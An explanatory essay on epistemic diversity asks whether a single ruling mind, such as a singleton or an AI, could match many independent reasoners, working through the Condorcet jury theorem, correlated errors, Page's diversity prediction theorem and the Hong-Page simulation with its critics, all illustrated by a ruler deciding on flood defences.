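# Epistemic diversity and whether a single mind can simulate many reasoners

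## What would it mean for one mind to stand in for many reasoners?

Epistemic diversity is variation among reasoners in the information, methods, starting assumptions or values that affect their conclusions. Philosophers, economists and political theorists have argued in several ways that groups with such differences find the truth better than one reasoner alone. One of the best-known arguments is the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. There are also arguments that a varied group can outdo a group of the ablest individuals, and that a science does better when its members split their efforts among rival approaches. Most of these arguments concern separate people and leave open whether one mind could get the same benefits by holding many viewpoints itself.

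### The singleton

The question matters most where one mind makes the final decisions for everybody. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces on everyone else.

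The definition requires a single agency at the top but leaves open how many reasoners there are beneath it and how free they are. A singleton "need not be monolithic", Bostrom writes, and could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent singleton might deliberately increase its internal diversity if that served its goals, for instance with evolutionary algorithms (programs that vary candidate solutions and keep the better ones). In a world republic whose citizens decide by vote, many people still reason at the top, so the hard case is a singleton in which one mind makes the final decisions.

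Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind, and thinks its main advantage would be solving global coordination problems, such as arms races. The drawback is that a bad singleton would be hard to correct. If one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake it, some of its people may emigrate, and reformers can copy its more successful neighbours. A singleton has no neighbours, so any correction would have to come from within, and with good enough surveillance and security technology a bad one might last indefinitely. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a range of different societies inside itself as a precaution.

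Whether one mind can stand in for many matters to a society that has not yet worked out what a good future is. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to look like. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time. If one mind could deliberate as well as many, a society could leave the thinking to one ruler without reaching worse conclusions, though it might lose a good deal else. Otherwise, doing so would damage its means of working out which future to aim for.

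### Four arrangements

A ruler governs lowland towns that flood every few years. The treasury can pay to build an embankment along the river or to move the towns uphill, but not both. The ruler leans towards the embankment and wants to know whether that is a mistake.

The simplest arrangement is one mind with one view. The ruler reads the flood records, thinks the matter over and decides. The ruler may be more capable than anyone else alive and may search hard for objections, but still has to think of each objection and judge how much it matters. Marvin Minsky proposed in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that any mind already consists of many small processes, each of them mindless. Those processes hold no opinions about embankments, so a mind made up of them can still have a single view.

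One mind can also consult sub-agents, which are reasoners that run inside a larger mind and have only the resources and influence it allows them. A human ruler can do this in a small way by imagining what a sceptical engineer would say. A machine ruler might run five complete reasoners, give one an engineer's training and another a lowland farmer's outlook, and let them argue at length. The ruler chooses the five and what each of them sees, and can stop them at any time. If four of the five favour moving the towns, the ruler can still build the embankment, and the sub-agents can't delay it.

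Many copies of one mind look more like a crowd than a single mind does. If the ruler makes five copies of itself and puts each in charge of a province, each copy will learn some things locally that the others do not know. But they will all have started with the same knowledge and habits of thought, so if the ruler overrates embankments, the copies probably will too. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) raises this problem for populations of AI agents, which may be independent in name but share underlying models, training data and systematic errors. If they do, their agreement may provide little independent evidence.

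*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which AI agents can vary. They can vary by chance, because generative models are probabilistic and the same model can answer differently on different runs. They can vary in perspective, using different heuristics (rules of thumb for attacking a problem) and building on one another's ideas while running on the same underlying model. They can also vary in constitution, meaning that their underlying models differ in training data or architecture. Copies can vary by chance and in perspective, but not in constitution. That limit matters because systems with different architectures should, according to the paper, make different kinds of reasoning errors. Sub-agents can vary in all three ways. A ruler could run five of them on five unrelated models, and each might then think less like the ruler than a copy with its own province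 does.

The remaining arrangement is many independent deliberators, meaning reasoners whose existence, resources and right to act do not depend on whoever they disagree with. In this version, the ruler consults five rival governors instead of five copies. The governors hold their provinces in their own right and have their own revenues and surveyors. The embankment needs stone from one province and labour from the rest. The ruler asks the same question, and four of the five again say that the towns should move. This time the ruler cannot go ahead anyway, because the governors can refuse to send the stone or labour. A ruler whom five rivals can block is not a singleton, although the six together might form one if they had a way of making joint decisions.

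Actual cases will often fall between these arrangements. A human adviser at court thinks independently and may know things the ruler does not, but depends on the ruler for a salary. The adviser is like a rival in knowledge but like a sub-agent in power, and Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* raises the worry that a lone ruler would end up surrounded by dependent yes-men. The researcher Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), contrasts "AI monotheism", in which one system takes all the power, with "AI polytheism", in which many compete, and observes that a singleton faces no checks and balances. Millidge also raises the possibility that AI agents could merge, which would make being one agent or several a matter of degree. Systems that start as rivals might therefore later agree to become sub-agents.

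### What the reasoners can differ in

Fehr (2011) calls a community epistemically diverse when its members hold a range of background assumptions and of theoretical and methodological perspectives. Concept Cartography's *epistemic diversity*, an online collection that quotes this definition, includes another that adds experience, expertise and access to information. Differences of sex, class or nationality are separate from epistemic diversity, though they often bring different experience and therefore different conclusions.

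A ruler with sub-agents can reproduce some of these kinds much more easily than others. Information is the clearest case. Suppose one governor's family has kept a gauge on a tributary for sixty years. Five sub-agents may learn more from the records the ruler already holds, but they cannot report a reading that never reached the ruler. The ruler could send for the gauge book if it knew the book existed and the governor was willing to hand it over.

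Differences in method are easier to simulate. Two engineers with the same records may disagree because one fits a curve to past floods while the other simulates rainfall and run-off. A ruler who knows both methods can assign one to each of two sub-agents and compare the answers.

Assumptions are a harder problem. The philosopher of science Longino argues in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) that data bear on a hypothesis only through background assumptions, so the same data can support different hypotheses for people with different assumptions. If everyone at court assumes that future rain will resemble past rain, the flood records may favour an embankment of moderate height, while someone who expects heavier rain will read the same records as a warning. The ruler can order a sub-agent to drop an assumption only if the ruler has noticed making it. Longino wants criticism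 from many points of view partly so that no set of assumptions prevails just because it is common or unnoticed.

People can also share all their evidence and still rank the options differently, because they want different things. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, use the term "evaluative diversity" for cases in which scientists assess the same approach by different but legitimate standards. Their historical example is research on photosynthesis. The chemist Justus von Liebig proposed a model in 1843 to help improve crops, and Adolf Baeyer proposed another in 1870 to explain the role of formaldehyde. Later researchers adapted parts of existing models to their own aims. In the flood case, one governor may care most about deaths in the worst year and another about keeping families near their old fields. The ruler can have sub-agents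 speak for both concerns, but the ruler's own values still determine how much each concern counts.

### Three jobs that other reasoners do

Other reasoners can help the ruler by producing ideas, judging them, and making sure that good criticism changes what is done. An arrangement may do one of these well and another badly.

Producing ideas seems to be the easiest job for sub-agents to take over, since having an idea doesn't require many people. One of the five might propose a lower, cheaper embankment that lets the worst floods spill onto farmland, with payments for lost harvests. Millidge's *Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* (2026) examines whether a singleton could do all the exploring it needs inside itself. That question is harder than this one example suggests.

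An evaluator decides which ideas to keep, fund or act on. With sub-agents, the ruler is normally the only evaluator. It judges even five very different proposals by a single standard, so a blind spot in that standard affects all of them. The ruler could let the sub-agents do some of the judging, but would still have to choose how much weight to give their verdicts.

A computer model by Michelini and Osorio gives some idea of what a second standard can add. Each research approach in the model is a series of design choices, each with two options. Simulated scientists change one choice at a time and keep the change if the result scores higher by their own standards. They also learn about approaches that others have explored. The model's settings determine how often scientists disagree about a component's worth and how many distinct opinions about it are available. Communities with mixed standards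 did best when members shared everything they had explored, including approaches they themselves thought poor, because another scientist could value what they had rejected. Under certain conditions, moderate disagreement over standards led scientists to more satisfying results than a uniform community reached.

The model scores each scientist by that scientist's own standards and averages the scores, so it measures how satisfied the scientists are. It does not show that mixed standards bring a community closer to a single truth. It does show how an idea can be lost when only one evaluator looks at it. A ruler who cares mainly about flood damage rejects the low embankment, and no one else hears of it. If there were several rival governors instead, the one who wants families to stay near their fields might have adopted it.

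The last job, acting on good objections, is the easiest to overlook. A ruler can collect excellent objections, judge them correctly and then carry on as before, out of pride or because the stone has already been ordered. Longino requires a community's beliefs and theories to change over time in response to criticism, which is more than tolerating dissent. She calls this uptake, and it is one of four conditions she sets for a scientific community's consensus to count as knowledge. The others are publicly recognised forums for criticism, publicly recognised standards that critics can appeal to, and equality of intellectual authority, which rules out a consensus that rests on political or economic power or on the exclusion of dissenters.

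Longino wrote about scientists, but her conditions carry over fairly well to a ruler's sub-agents. The ruler can give the five sub-agents a forum and a set of standards, and can choose when to give them uptake. Equality of authority is more doubtful. Longino allows that people with a poor record or little training may carry less weight on a given matter, but a sub-agent's influence depends on what the ruler permits, however good its arguments are.

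The rivals' power to refuse gets them a hearing, but it doesn't make their criticism sound, so we can't yet conclude that they pass where the sub-agents fail. Suppose the governor with the quarry opposes the embankment because the displaced townspeople would settle in her province and pay taxes to her. She can halt the work just as easily as the governor with sixty years of gauge readings can. If she changes the policy this way, she does it through the economic power that Longino wants to keep out of a consensus, not through argument.

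Anyone who claims that many reasoners do better than one has to say which feature of the rivals is responsible. The rivals are separate minds, whose thinking the ruler doesn't control. They may have separate errors, going wrong on different questions from the ruler and from each other. They also have separate power, since they can keep the stone. A group can have some of these features without the others. Copies of the ruler that hold provinces in their own right have separate power but much the same errors, while sub-agents on five unrelated models might have separate errors and no power. If a benefit depends only on separate errors, a careful ruler could perhaps get it without sharing power.

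## When do more voters make a group more reliable, and what does shared error cost?

The Condorcet jury theorem is a good test of whether separate errors are enough, because its premises don't involve power. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published it in 1785. It concerns a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. For the ruler of the flooded towns, suppose the correct option is the one that would save more lives over the next century. Each voter chooses the option they believe is correct, and the majority wins.

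The theorem has two premises. The competence premise is that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and that p is above one half. The independence premise is that whether one voter is right carries no information about whether another is. If both hold, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

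The exact figure comes from adding up all the ways in which a majority can be right. For an odd number of voters k, Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give the probability as

P(k) = Σ C(k, h) · pʰ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʰ

where h is the number of voters who are right, the sum runs from h = (k + 1)/2 to h = k, and C(k, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of k. Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. Exactly two of them can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, which makes 0.432. All three are right with probability 0.216. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a little better than any one voter. With eleven voters the figure is about 0.75, and with 101 it is about 0.98.

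If each voter is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of three voters is wrong fairly often. Among 101 voters, about 61 are right on average, and the number rarely falls below 51. More accurate voters need a much smaller group to be reliable. Grofman and colleagues note that when each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority in a group of thirteen is right more than 99% of the time.

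By the same arithmetic, adding voters makes a group less reliable when each voter is worse than chance. At a competence of 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.35 among three voters, 0.25 among eleven and 0.02 among 101. A large group magnifies whatever tendency its members have, so someone consulting 101 such voters would do better to ask only one of them, or to do the opposite of what the majority recommends.

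Equal competence matters too, though less in very large groups. When voters differ, the majority still approaches certainty as the group grows, provided their average competence is above one half. In a small group, an average above one half doesn't guarantee that the majority will usually be right. Grofman and colleagues give the example of one voter who is always right and two who are right 28% of the time. Their average is 0.52, but their majority is right only 48% of the time. Adding weaker voters to a strong one can also make the decision less reliable. If a ruler with a competence of 0.9 takes an equal vote with two advisers at 0.6, the majority's competence is only 0.79. Without the ruler, it would take about forty independent advisers at 0.6 to reach 0.9.

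### Why separate ballots do not make separate errors

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters who never talk to each other and vote in secret may still not be independent, because a common cause can make their votes correlated. The entry lists three kinds of common cause: shared evidence, such as a witness report; shared ways of seeing a problem, which come from a common language, method or set of hypotheses; and shared conditions unrelated to the question, such as noise or heat in the room.

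Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and keeps them apart so that they can't influence each other. But they all read the same public figures, and if those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will be wrong together. A theoretical assumption they all learned as students, or weather that gives them all headaches, can have the same effect. For AI agents, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, point to common causes beyond shared training data, namely shared biases from later training and prompts that push several agents the same way.

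For this reason most modern versions of the theorem use conditional independence, which means that, given the facts of the case, knowing whether one voter is right doesn't help you predict whether another is. How strict this condition is depends on what "the facts" include. If they include only which option is correct, the economists don't meet it, since an error by one of them is a sign that the figures are misleading and that the others are wrong too. If they also include the figures, the textbooks and the weather, the economists may meet it, because only private factors, such as who slept badly, are left to vary.

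A simple model shows how a common cause can cancel the benefit of adding voters. In 1989 Boland, Proschan and Tong added an opinion leader to the theorem. Each voter copies the leader with some fixed probability and otherwise votes independently, and the leader is as competent as everyone else. Suppose each person's competence is 0.6 and each voter copies the leader half the time. When the leader is right, each voter is right with probability 0.8, and a large majority is almost sure to be right. When the leader is wrong, that probability drops to 0.3, and a large majority is almost sure to be wrong. A large crowd is therefore right with probability of about 0.6, the same as a single voter.

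Less copying does much less damage. At a competence of 0.6, voters who copy the leader less than one time in six are still more likely than not to be right when the leader is wrong, so the majority's chance of being right still approaches certainty as the group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives a more general bound that agrees with this figure. A large group can stay reliable under some shared influence, provided that the influence cannot lead most of its members into error at once.

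### How many votes a correlated group is worth

Statisticians measure shared error with a correlation, r. Score each voter 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If r is 0 for every pair of voters, knowing one score does not help to predict another, and if r is 1, all the scores are the same. The share of voters who are right then varies from question to question, and its variance is

p(1 − p) · (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

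With independent voters, r is 0 and the variance is p(1 − p)/k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. Condorcet's result depends on this shrinkage. With any fixed positive correlation, the variance approaches r · p(1 − p) instead, and adding voters cannot bring it below that.

Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent votes would have as little variance as the correlated ones:

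k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. If r is 0.25, the limit is four: eleven voters are worth about 3.1 votes, and 101 are worth about 3.9. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine AI models and got an effective number of about 2.2.

Karge shows that when the opinion leader and the voters are equally competent, r is the square of the probability that a voter copies the leader. Voters who copy half the time therefore have a correlation of 0.25 and at most four effective votes. But if everyone has a competence of 0.6, a majority of four independent voters would be right more than 60% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss, while the majority of a large crowd with a leader would not. The effective number describes how steady the share of correct votes is, and the crowd's majority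 can be more or less accurate than a majority of that many independent voters.

Correlation describes voters two at a time, but a majority's accuracy depends on how errors are distributed across the whole group. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) shows this for groups as small as three. Its model assumes that voters share a level of competence that varies from question to question. Under that assumption, the accuracy of a three-person majority falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ to p as the correlation rises from 0 to 1. With p at 0.6, accuracy falls from 0.648 to 0.6, so complete correlation eliminates the group's entire gain from voting.

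Negative correlation, where one voter's mistake makes another's less likely, can also help a group. If the five governors are each right on three questions out of five, and their mistakes rotate so that exactly two of them are wrong every time, the majority is always right, although each governor has a competence of only 0.6. The majority can also do worse than its members. If all five are right on a third of the questions and only two are right on the rest, each can still have a competence of 0.6, but the majority is right only a third of the time.

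According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can still outperform the average voter when votes are correlated, and that negative dependence between groups can raise accuracy even if some voters know little. Kaniovski (2008) found that enlarging a positively correlated jury can make it worse up to a certain size and better after that. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that a large electorate can still approach the correct answer if the average covariance between voters (an unscaled measure of how their votes vary together) becomes small as the electorate grows. That could happen if people influence their neighbours but hardly anyone else, but not if a fixed share of everyone's opinion came from one newspaper.

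### Questions that mislead everyone

Shared error can come from misleading questions as well as from a leader or a newspaper. Suppose 80% of the questions a council faces are fair, and each member answers these correctly with probability 0.7. The other 20% are misleading, perhaps because the records point the wrong way, and each member answers these correctly with probability 0.2. Average competence is again 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Once we know which kind of question the council faces, its members' errors are independent.

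As the council grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right on the fair questions and wrong on the misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 0.8. The table compares this council with independent voters and with voters who copy a leader half the time. Average competence is 0.6 in every row.

| Source of error | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1 |
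| One question in five misleads everyone | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Each voter copies a leader half the time | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With three or eleven members, the council with misleading questions is about as reliable as an independent one. The shared error noticeably reduces reliability only in large groups, where people are most inclined to trust a majority. A ruler who tested a small council, then enlarged it tenfold and expected Condorcet's figures to hold, would be badly overconfident.

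Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, turns this difficulty into a general objection to the theorem. He argues that whether its premises are justified depends on what "probability" covers. If it covers a single, fixed problem, such as one particular trial with its witnesses, evidence and courtroom, then the common causes are held constant and it is reasonable to assume independence. It is not reasonable to assume competence, because this may be a trial in which an innocent defendant confesses to protect the real murderer, and most judges would then get it wrong. An outside observer usually cannot rule this out without already knowing who did it, which would make the vote unnecessary.

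The probability that a voter is right can instead be defined over a whole class of problems, such as all criminal trials. The competence assumption is then reasonable, since misleading trials are presumably a minority. Dietrich adds that people who noticed they were wrong more often than right could improve by reversing their judgements. But the independence assumption fails. If we learn that 99 of the first 100 voters got a case wrong, something about the case probably misled them, so the next voter is probably wrong too. If votes were independent, we could infer nothing about that voter from the 99 errors.

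So each premise is defensible on one reading of "probability" and doubtful on the other, but the theorem requires both to hold on the same reading. In the council with misleading questions, for example, each member has a 0.6 chance of being right over all the questions, but their votes have a correlation of one sixth. On any single question their votes are independent, but on one question in five each member has only a 0.2 chance of being right.

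Dietrich and Spiekermann respond with a revised theorem that has weaker premises. Votes need to be independent only once the problem and all their common causes are held fixed. Voters need not have a competence above one half on every problem, but they must face problems on which their competence is 0.6 at least as often as problems on which it is 0.4, and likewise for every other pair of values equally far above and below one half. Under these premises, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones. But as groups grow, their accuracy approaches the proportion of easy problems, where competence is above one half, plus half the proportion of problems where it is exactly one half. If 80% of problems are easy and 20% are hard, the limit is 0.8.

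The council above has this limit but narrowly fails the competence condition, because its members sometimes have a competence of 0.2 and never one of 0.8. Raising their competence on misleading questions to 0.3 would satisfy the condition without changing the limit. The condition matters because without it a large group can be less reliable than one person. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half of all problems are easy, with a competence of 0.99, and half are slightly misleading, with a competence of 0.49. One voter is right 74% of the time. A very large group is almost always right on the easy problems and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right about 50% of the time.

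Ladha had reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different argument. He assumed that an observer cannot tell the voters apart, so swapping any two would not change the observer's expectations. Under further technical conditions, the observer should trust the majority more than any individual voter but should not, except in extreme cases, become certain that a huge majority is right.

If the limit is 0.8, adding voters cannot raise it, but turning misleading questions into fair ones would. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore conclude that deliberation and education matter more than the original theorem suggests. Their conclusion goes against the common worry that discussion spoils a vote by making people think alike. Suppose the governor whose family kept the river gauge reads out sixty years of measurements. The five governors will agree more often, so their effective number of votes will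 fall. But if the readings raise everyone's competence to 0.9, the group will be right at least 90% of the time, even if all five always vote the same way. Five fully independent governors at 0.6 would be right 68% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such discussion as reducing the diversity between people while increasing the diversity of sources within each person.

### Averages instead of votes

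Many questions call for a number, and then a group can average its members' estimates. The social scientist Scott Page, in the book *The Difference*, popularised an identity for this case, the diversity prediction theorem:

group error = average individual error − diversity

Group error is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the truth. Average individual error is the average squared distance between each estimate and the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average.

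Three surveyors estimate that the next great flood will rise 4, 7 and 10 metres, and it rises 8. Their squared errors are 16, 1 and 4, with a mean of 7. Their average estimate is 7 metres, and the squared distances of the three estimates from that average are 9, 0 and 9, with a mean of 6. The group's squared error is therefore 7 − 6 = 1, which matches the squared distance between the average estimate of 7 metres and the true height of 8.

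Unlike the jury theorem, this result does not require the members to be competent or independent. It follows from algebra and holds for any set of numbers. The squared error of the group's average is never larger than the average squared error of its members, and it is smaller whenever the members disagree. The group may still not beat its best member, and in this case the surveyor who said 7 metres did exactly as well as the group.

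The identity implies that more diversity reduces the group's error only if average individual error rises by less than diversity does. Suppose the surveyors are told to be bolder, and the outer two move their estimates to 1 and 13 metres. Diversity rises from 6 to 24, but average individual error rises from 7 to 25, so the group's error is still 1. A ruler therefore gains nothing by ordering sub-agents to spread out their guesses.

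Diversity also does not protect a group from a mistake that all its members share. If the three surveyors use a faulty instrument that adds 3 metres to every estimate, they now say 7, 10 and 13. They disagree as much as before, so diversity is still 6, and the fault cannot be detected from their disagreement alone. But average individual error is now 10, and the group's error has risen from 1 to 4. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it does not reduce the error they share.

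### What makes a vote count

These results do not depend on how many distinct persons cast the votes or what they own. Five rival governors who studied at the same academy and read the same gauge may be worth fewer effective votes than five sub-agents, if the sub-agents' errors are independent. Whether different AI models, or copies of one model, meet that condition has to be measured.

A ruler who designs the voters may even have an advantage over a society that does not, because the ruler could try to build sub-agents that compensate for each other's weaknesses. Separate people have no particular reason to take turns making mistakes, as the governors did in the example with negative correlation. But as with assumptions, the ruler can correct only for the weaknesses it has noticed.

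If the sub-agents made predictions about the last thirty floods, the ruler can check how often they were wrong together. But the ruler can't tell from those records whether the present question is one of the misleading ones, for the reason Dietrich gives. For questions whose answers are never discovered, perhaps including many moral ones, the ruler has no such records.

Sub-agents that depend on the ruler can also come to share its errors, because they may learn what it likes to hear and treat it as an opinion leader. If the ruler and the sub-agents each have a competence of 0.6, and each sub-agent defers to the ruler instead of judging for itself more than one time in six, even an enormous council will be no more reliable than the ruler alone. The remedy is to stop the sub-agents from knowing or caring what the ruler thinks, which does not obviously require giving them resources of their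 own.

Condorcet also assumed that the majority decides. A council of 101 independent sub-agents would be right 98% of the time, but a ruler who overrides the council whenever they disagree would still be right only 60% of the time.

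## Does a diverse group beat a group of the ablest?

Voters in the jury theorem choose between options they are given. Often the harder task is to find a good option, and a ruler weighing an embankment against moving the towns may have missed a better scheme. For tasks of this kind, Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued under the slogan "diversity trumps ability" that variety in a group can matter more than the ability of its members. By variety they meant differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions.

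### A search around a ring

Hong and Page's main evidence is a computer simulation. It places 2,000 possible solutions around a ring and gives each a random height, where higher means better. In the ruler's case, each solution could be a different flood scheme. Knowing the height of one solution doesn't help predict the height of the next.

Each problem solver is a search rule with three different step sizes between 1 and 12, used in a fixed order, which makes 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. Suppose a solver with steps of 3, 7 and 12 starts at point 500, which has a height of 62. It checks 3 points ahead, finds a height of 40 at point 503 and stays. It checks 7 ahead, finds 71 at point 507 and moves there. From 507 it checks 12 ahead, finds 55 and stays. Then it returns to its first step, finds 88 at point 510 and moves again. If the points 7, 12 and 3 ahead of 510 are all lower, it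 stops. A solver's ability is its average stopping height across all 2,000 starting points.

In a group, the first member searches until it can't get any higher, the second continues from there, and they keep taking turns until none of them can find an improvement. The group's score is again an average across all starting points.

Hong and Page compared the ten searchers who scored highest alone with ten picked at random. In one typical run, the best ten averaged 87.1 individually, against 85.6 for the random ten, but the random ten scored 94.7 as a group and the best ten 93.2. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the experiment with groups of nine on 1,000 different rings. The random groups averaged 94.82, against 92.53 for the groups of the best searchers, and scored higher on 97.6% of the rings.

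The best searchers do worse as a group because they are too similar. On one of the rings, steps of 4 and 12 happened to work well, and all nine of the best searchers had both. Together they had only five of the twelve step sizes, while nine searchers picked at random have about eleven on average. A group with five step sizes gets stuck at any point higher than the five points it can reach from there, which on a random ring is about one point in six. A group with eleven step sizes gets stuck at about one in twelve.

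The members of the random group are also nearly as able as those of the best group. In Hong and Page's typical run, the best of the 1,320 searchers scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The simulation therefore doesn't show that variety can make up for a large gap in skill.

### The theorem and its critics

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they offered as the logic behind the simulation. It concerns a pool of solvers who are all looking for the same best solution, and it has four main conditions:

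- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- At any solution short of the best, at least one solver in the pool can find an improvement.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

Groups come from random draws in which the same solver can appear many times. According to the theorem, with probability 1, there are group sizes at which a random group beats an equally large group of the best solvers, provided the best are chosen from a large enough draw.

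Weymark (2015) pointed out in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* that the conditions can't all hold when there are only two options. The third condition would then require a solver who moves from the worse option to the better one. But that solver would always find the best solution, which the second condition forbids. So the theorem doesn't apply to the ruler's choice between the embankment and the move, only to the search for further schemes.

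In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson explains the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. A group of fifty chosen by rolling the die will almost certainly include all six. Together the six always reach the best solution, because one of them can improve on anything else. The fifty best solvers from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly all be copies of the single best one, and the theorem assumes that fifty copies do no better than one. The random group does better because it has all six solvers, whereas the best solver alone sometimes fails.

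Thompson concludes that the theorem is trivial and irrelevant to hiring, since no employer can choose fifty people from six applicants. She also shows that the published version is false, because its third condition requires only that, at every solution short of the best, some solver moves to a different one. If two solutions are equally good, solvers can move back and forth between them without getting closer to the best one. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value.

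She next objects that the theorem does not explain the simulation, because the simulation breaks the theorem's conditions. In one version, Hong and Page used steps of up to 20 on a ring of 2,000 points. A searcher at the second-highest point can then reach the highest only if it lies within the next 20 points, and the chance of that is about one in a hundred. Otherwise every searcher in the pool gets stuck at the second-highest point.

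Thompson also argued that the random groups won because they were random, not because they were diverse. She built groups with the greatest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than a typical random group.

Grim and colleagues describe several replies to the critique. They say Page showed in 2015 that one part of it is easy to work around, and that Page's book *The Difference* had already added an assumption that deals with ties. Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that the other parts do little harm to how political theorists use the result. Kuehn's defense seems to hold for theorists who claim only that a diverse group can beat a group of the ablest, but not for those who cite the theorem as proof that it will.

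Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, gave a better answer to the objection about randomness in 2019. He argued that on some measures of diversity, diverse groups clearly beat random ones. Hong and Page's measure compares step sizes position by position, so it counts the searchers (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although they have the same three steps. With steps of up to 20, ten searchers can be as diverse as possible on this measure with only ten different step sizes among them, whereas ten random searchers have about sixteen on average. The online supplement to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* tests groups that repeat step sizes as little as possible. These groups beat random ones at every setting in the comparison, so the range of steps explains the result better than randomness does.

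Hong and Page introduce their paper with an employer who tests 1,000 applicants and could hire either twenty high scorers or twenty people at random. In *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) objects that the theorem does not address this choice, because it compares copies of the best solver with a group large enough to include that solver and everyone needed to help.

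The conclusion also depends on the assumption that copies of a solver add nothing. If two copies of a good engineer could divide the work, the conclusion would no longer be guaranteed. It can also fail if two solvers tie for best, because each may succeed where the other gets stuck. Romaniega proves a reverse theorem, in which the ablest group wins, by assuming that the diverse group loses a little ability and that its members can reach a deadlock. Romaniega attaches no social meaning to this theorem and uses it only to show how much the outcome depends on the choice of assumptions.

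Thompson and Romaniega are right about the theorem. The repaired theorem is true, but it gives an employer no reason to prefer random applicants to the best ones. Their criticism applies less to the simulation, because its groups of the best contain ten different searchers and no copies. The simulation does compare the two groups an employer would choose between, though only on one artificial kind of problem.

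The result has had most influence in political theory. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Hélène Landemore argues that a democracy's collective intelligence depends more on differences in how its citizens think than on their individual ability. Landemore and Sakai (2024) systematically reviewed later work on the model in *Revisiting Plato's Cave* and concluded that it generally supports the case for inclusive deliberation but also supports bringing experts back in for some questions.

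### When ability carries over

On a random ring, the best searchers are the luckiest ones. Steps of 4 and 12 worked well on the ring described above, but none of the nine best searchers on the next two rings used either step. Grim and colleagues argue that an expert must do well on new problems of the same type. Someone who can judge the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should be able to judge next year's. A random ring has no experts in this sense, because success on one ring doesn't predict success on another.

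To allow for expertise, they smoothed the rings. They gave random heights to only some of the points and joined these with straight slopes, so that a point near a good solution was usually good too. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the points with random heights. With twelve step sizes and a relay, random groups beat groups of the best when the factor was below about 4 and lost to them when it was higher. The margin was small. At a factor of 6, groups of the best scored 0.760 and random groups 0.756, out of a maximum of 1.

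When Grim and colleagues ran all 1,320 searchers on pairs of equally smooth rings, a searcher's score on one ring also became a much better predictor of its score on the other as the rings got smoother. At a factor of 10, nearly all of the best searchers had a step of 1, which climbs a slope to its top, and a step of 12, which can jump across a valley. Random groups lost their advantage at roughly the point where the best searchers could reasonably be called experts.

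Random groups can regain the advantage on smooth rings if there are more methods to choose from. At a factor of 8, they pulled ahead again once step sizes ranged up to 24. They also did better when they used a tournament instead of a relay. In a tournament, all members search from the same point at once, and the best point anyone finds becomes the next starting point. The choice between the two matters on smoother rings, although Hong and Page had reported that it made little difference.

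On smoother rings, the best groups mixed top performers with randomly chosen members. According to the supplement, a relay team of nine did best with seven or eight top performers and one or two random members. In a tournament, three or four top performers were enough. A ruler picking nine advisers would therefore do well to include both experts and people who think differently, in proportions that depend on the problem and on how the group works.

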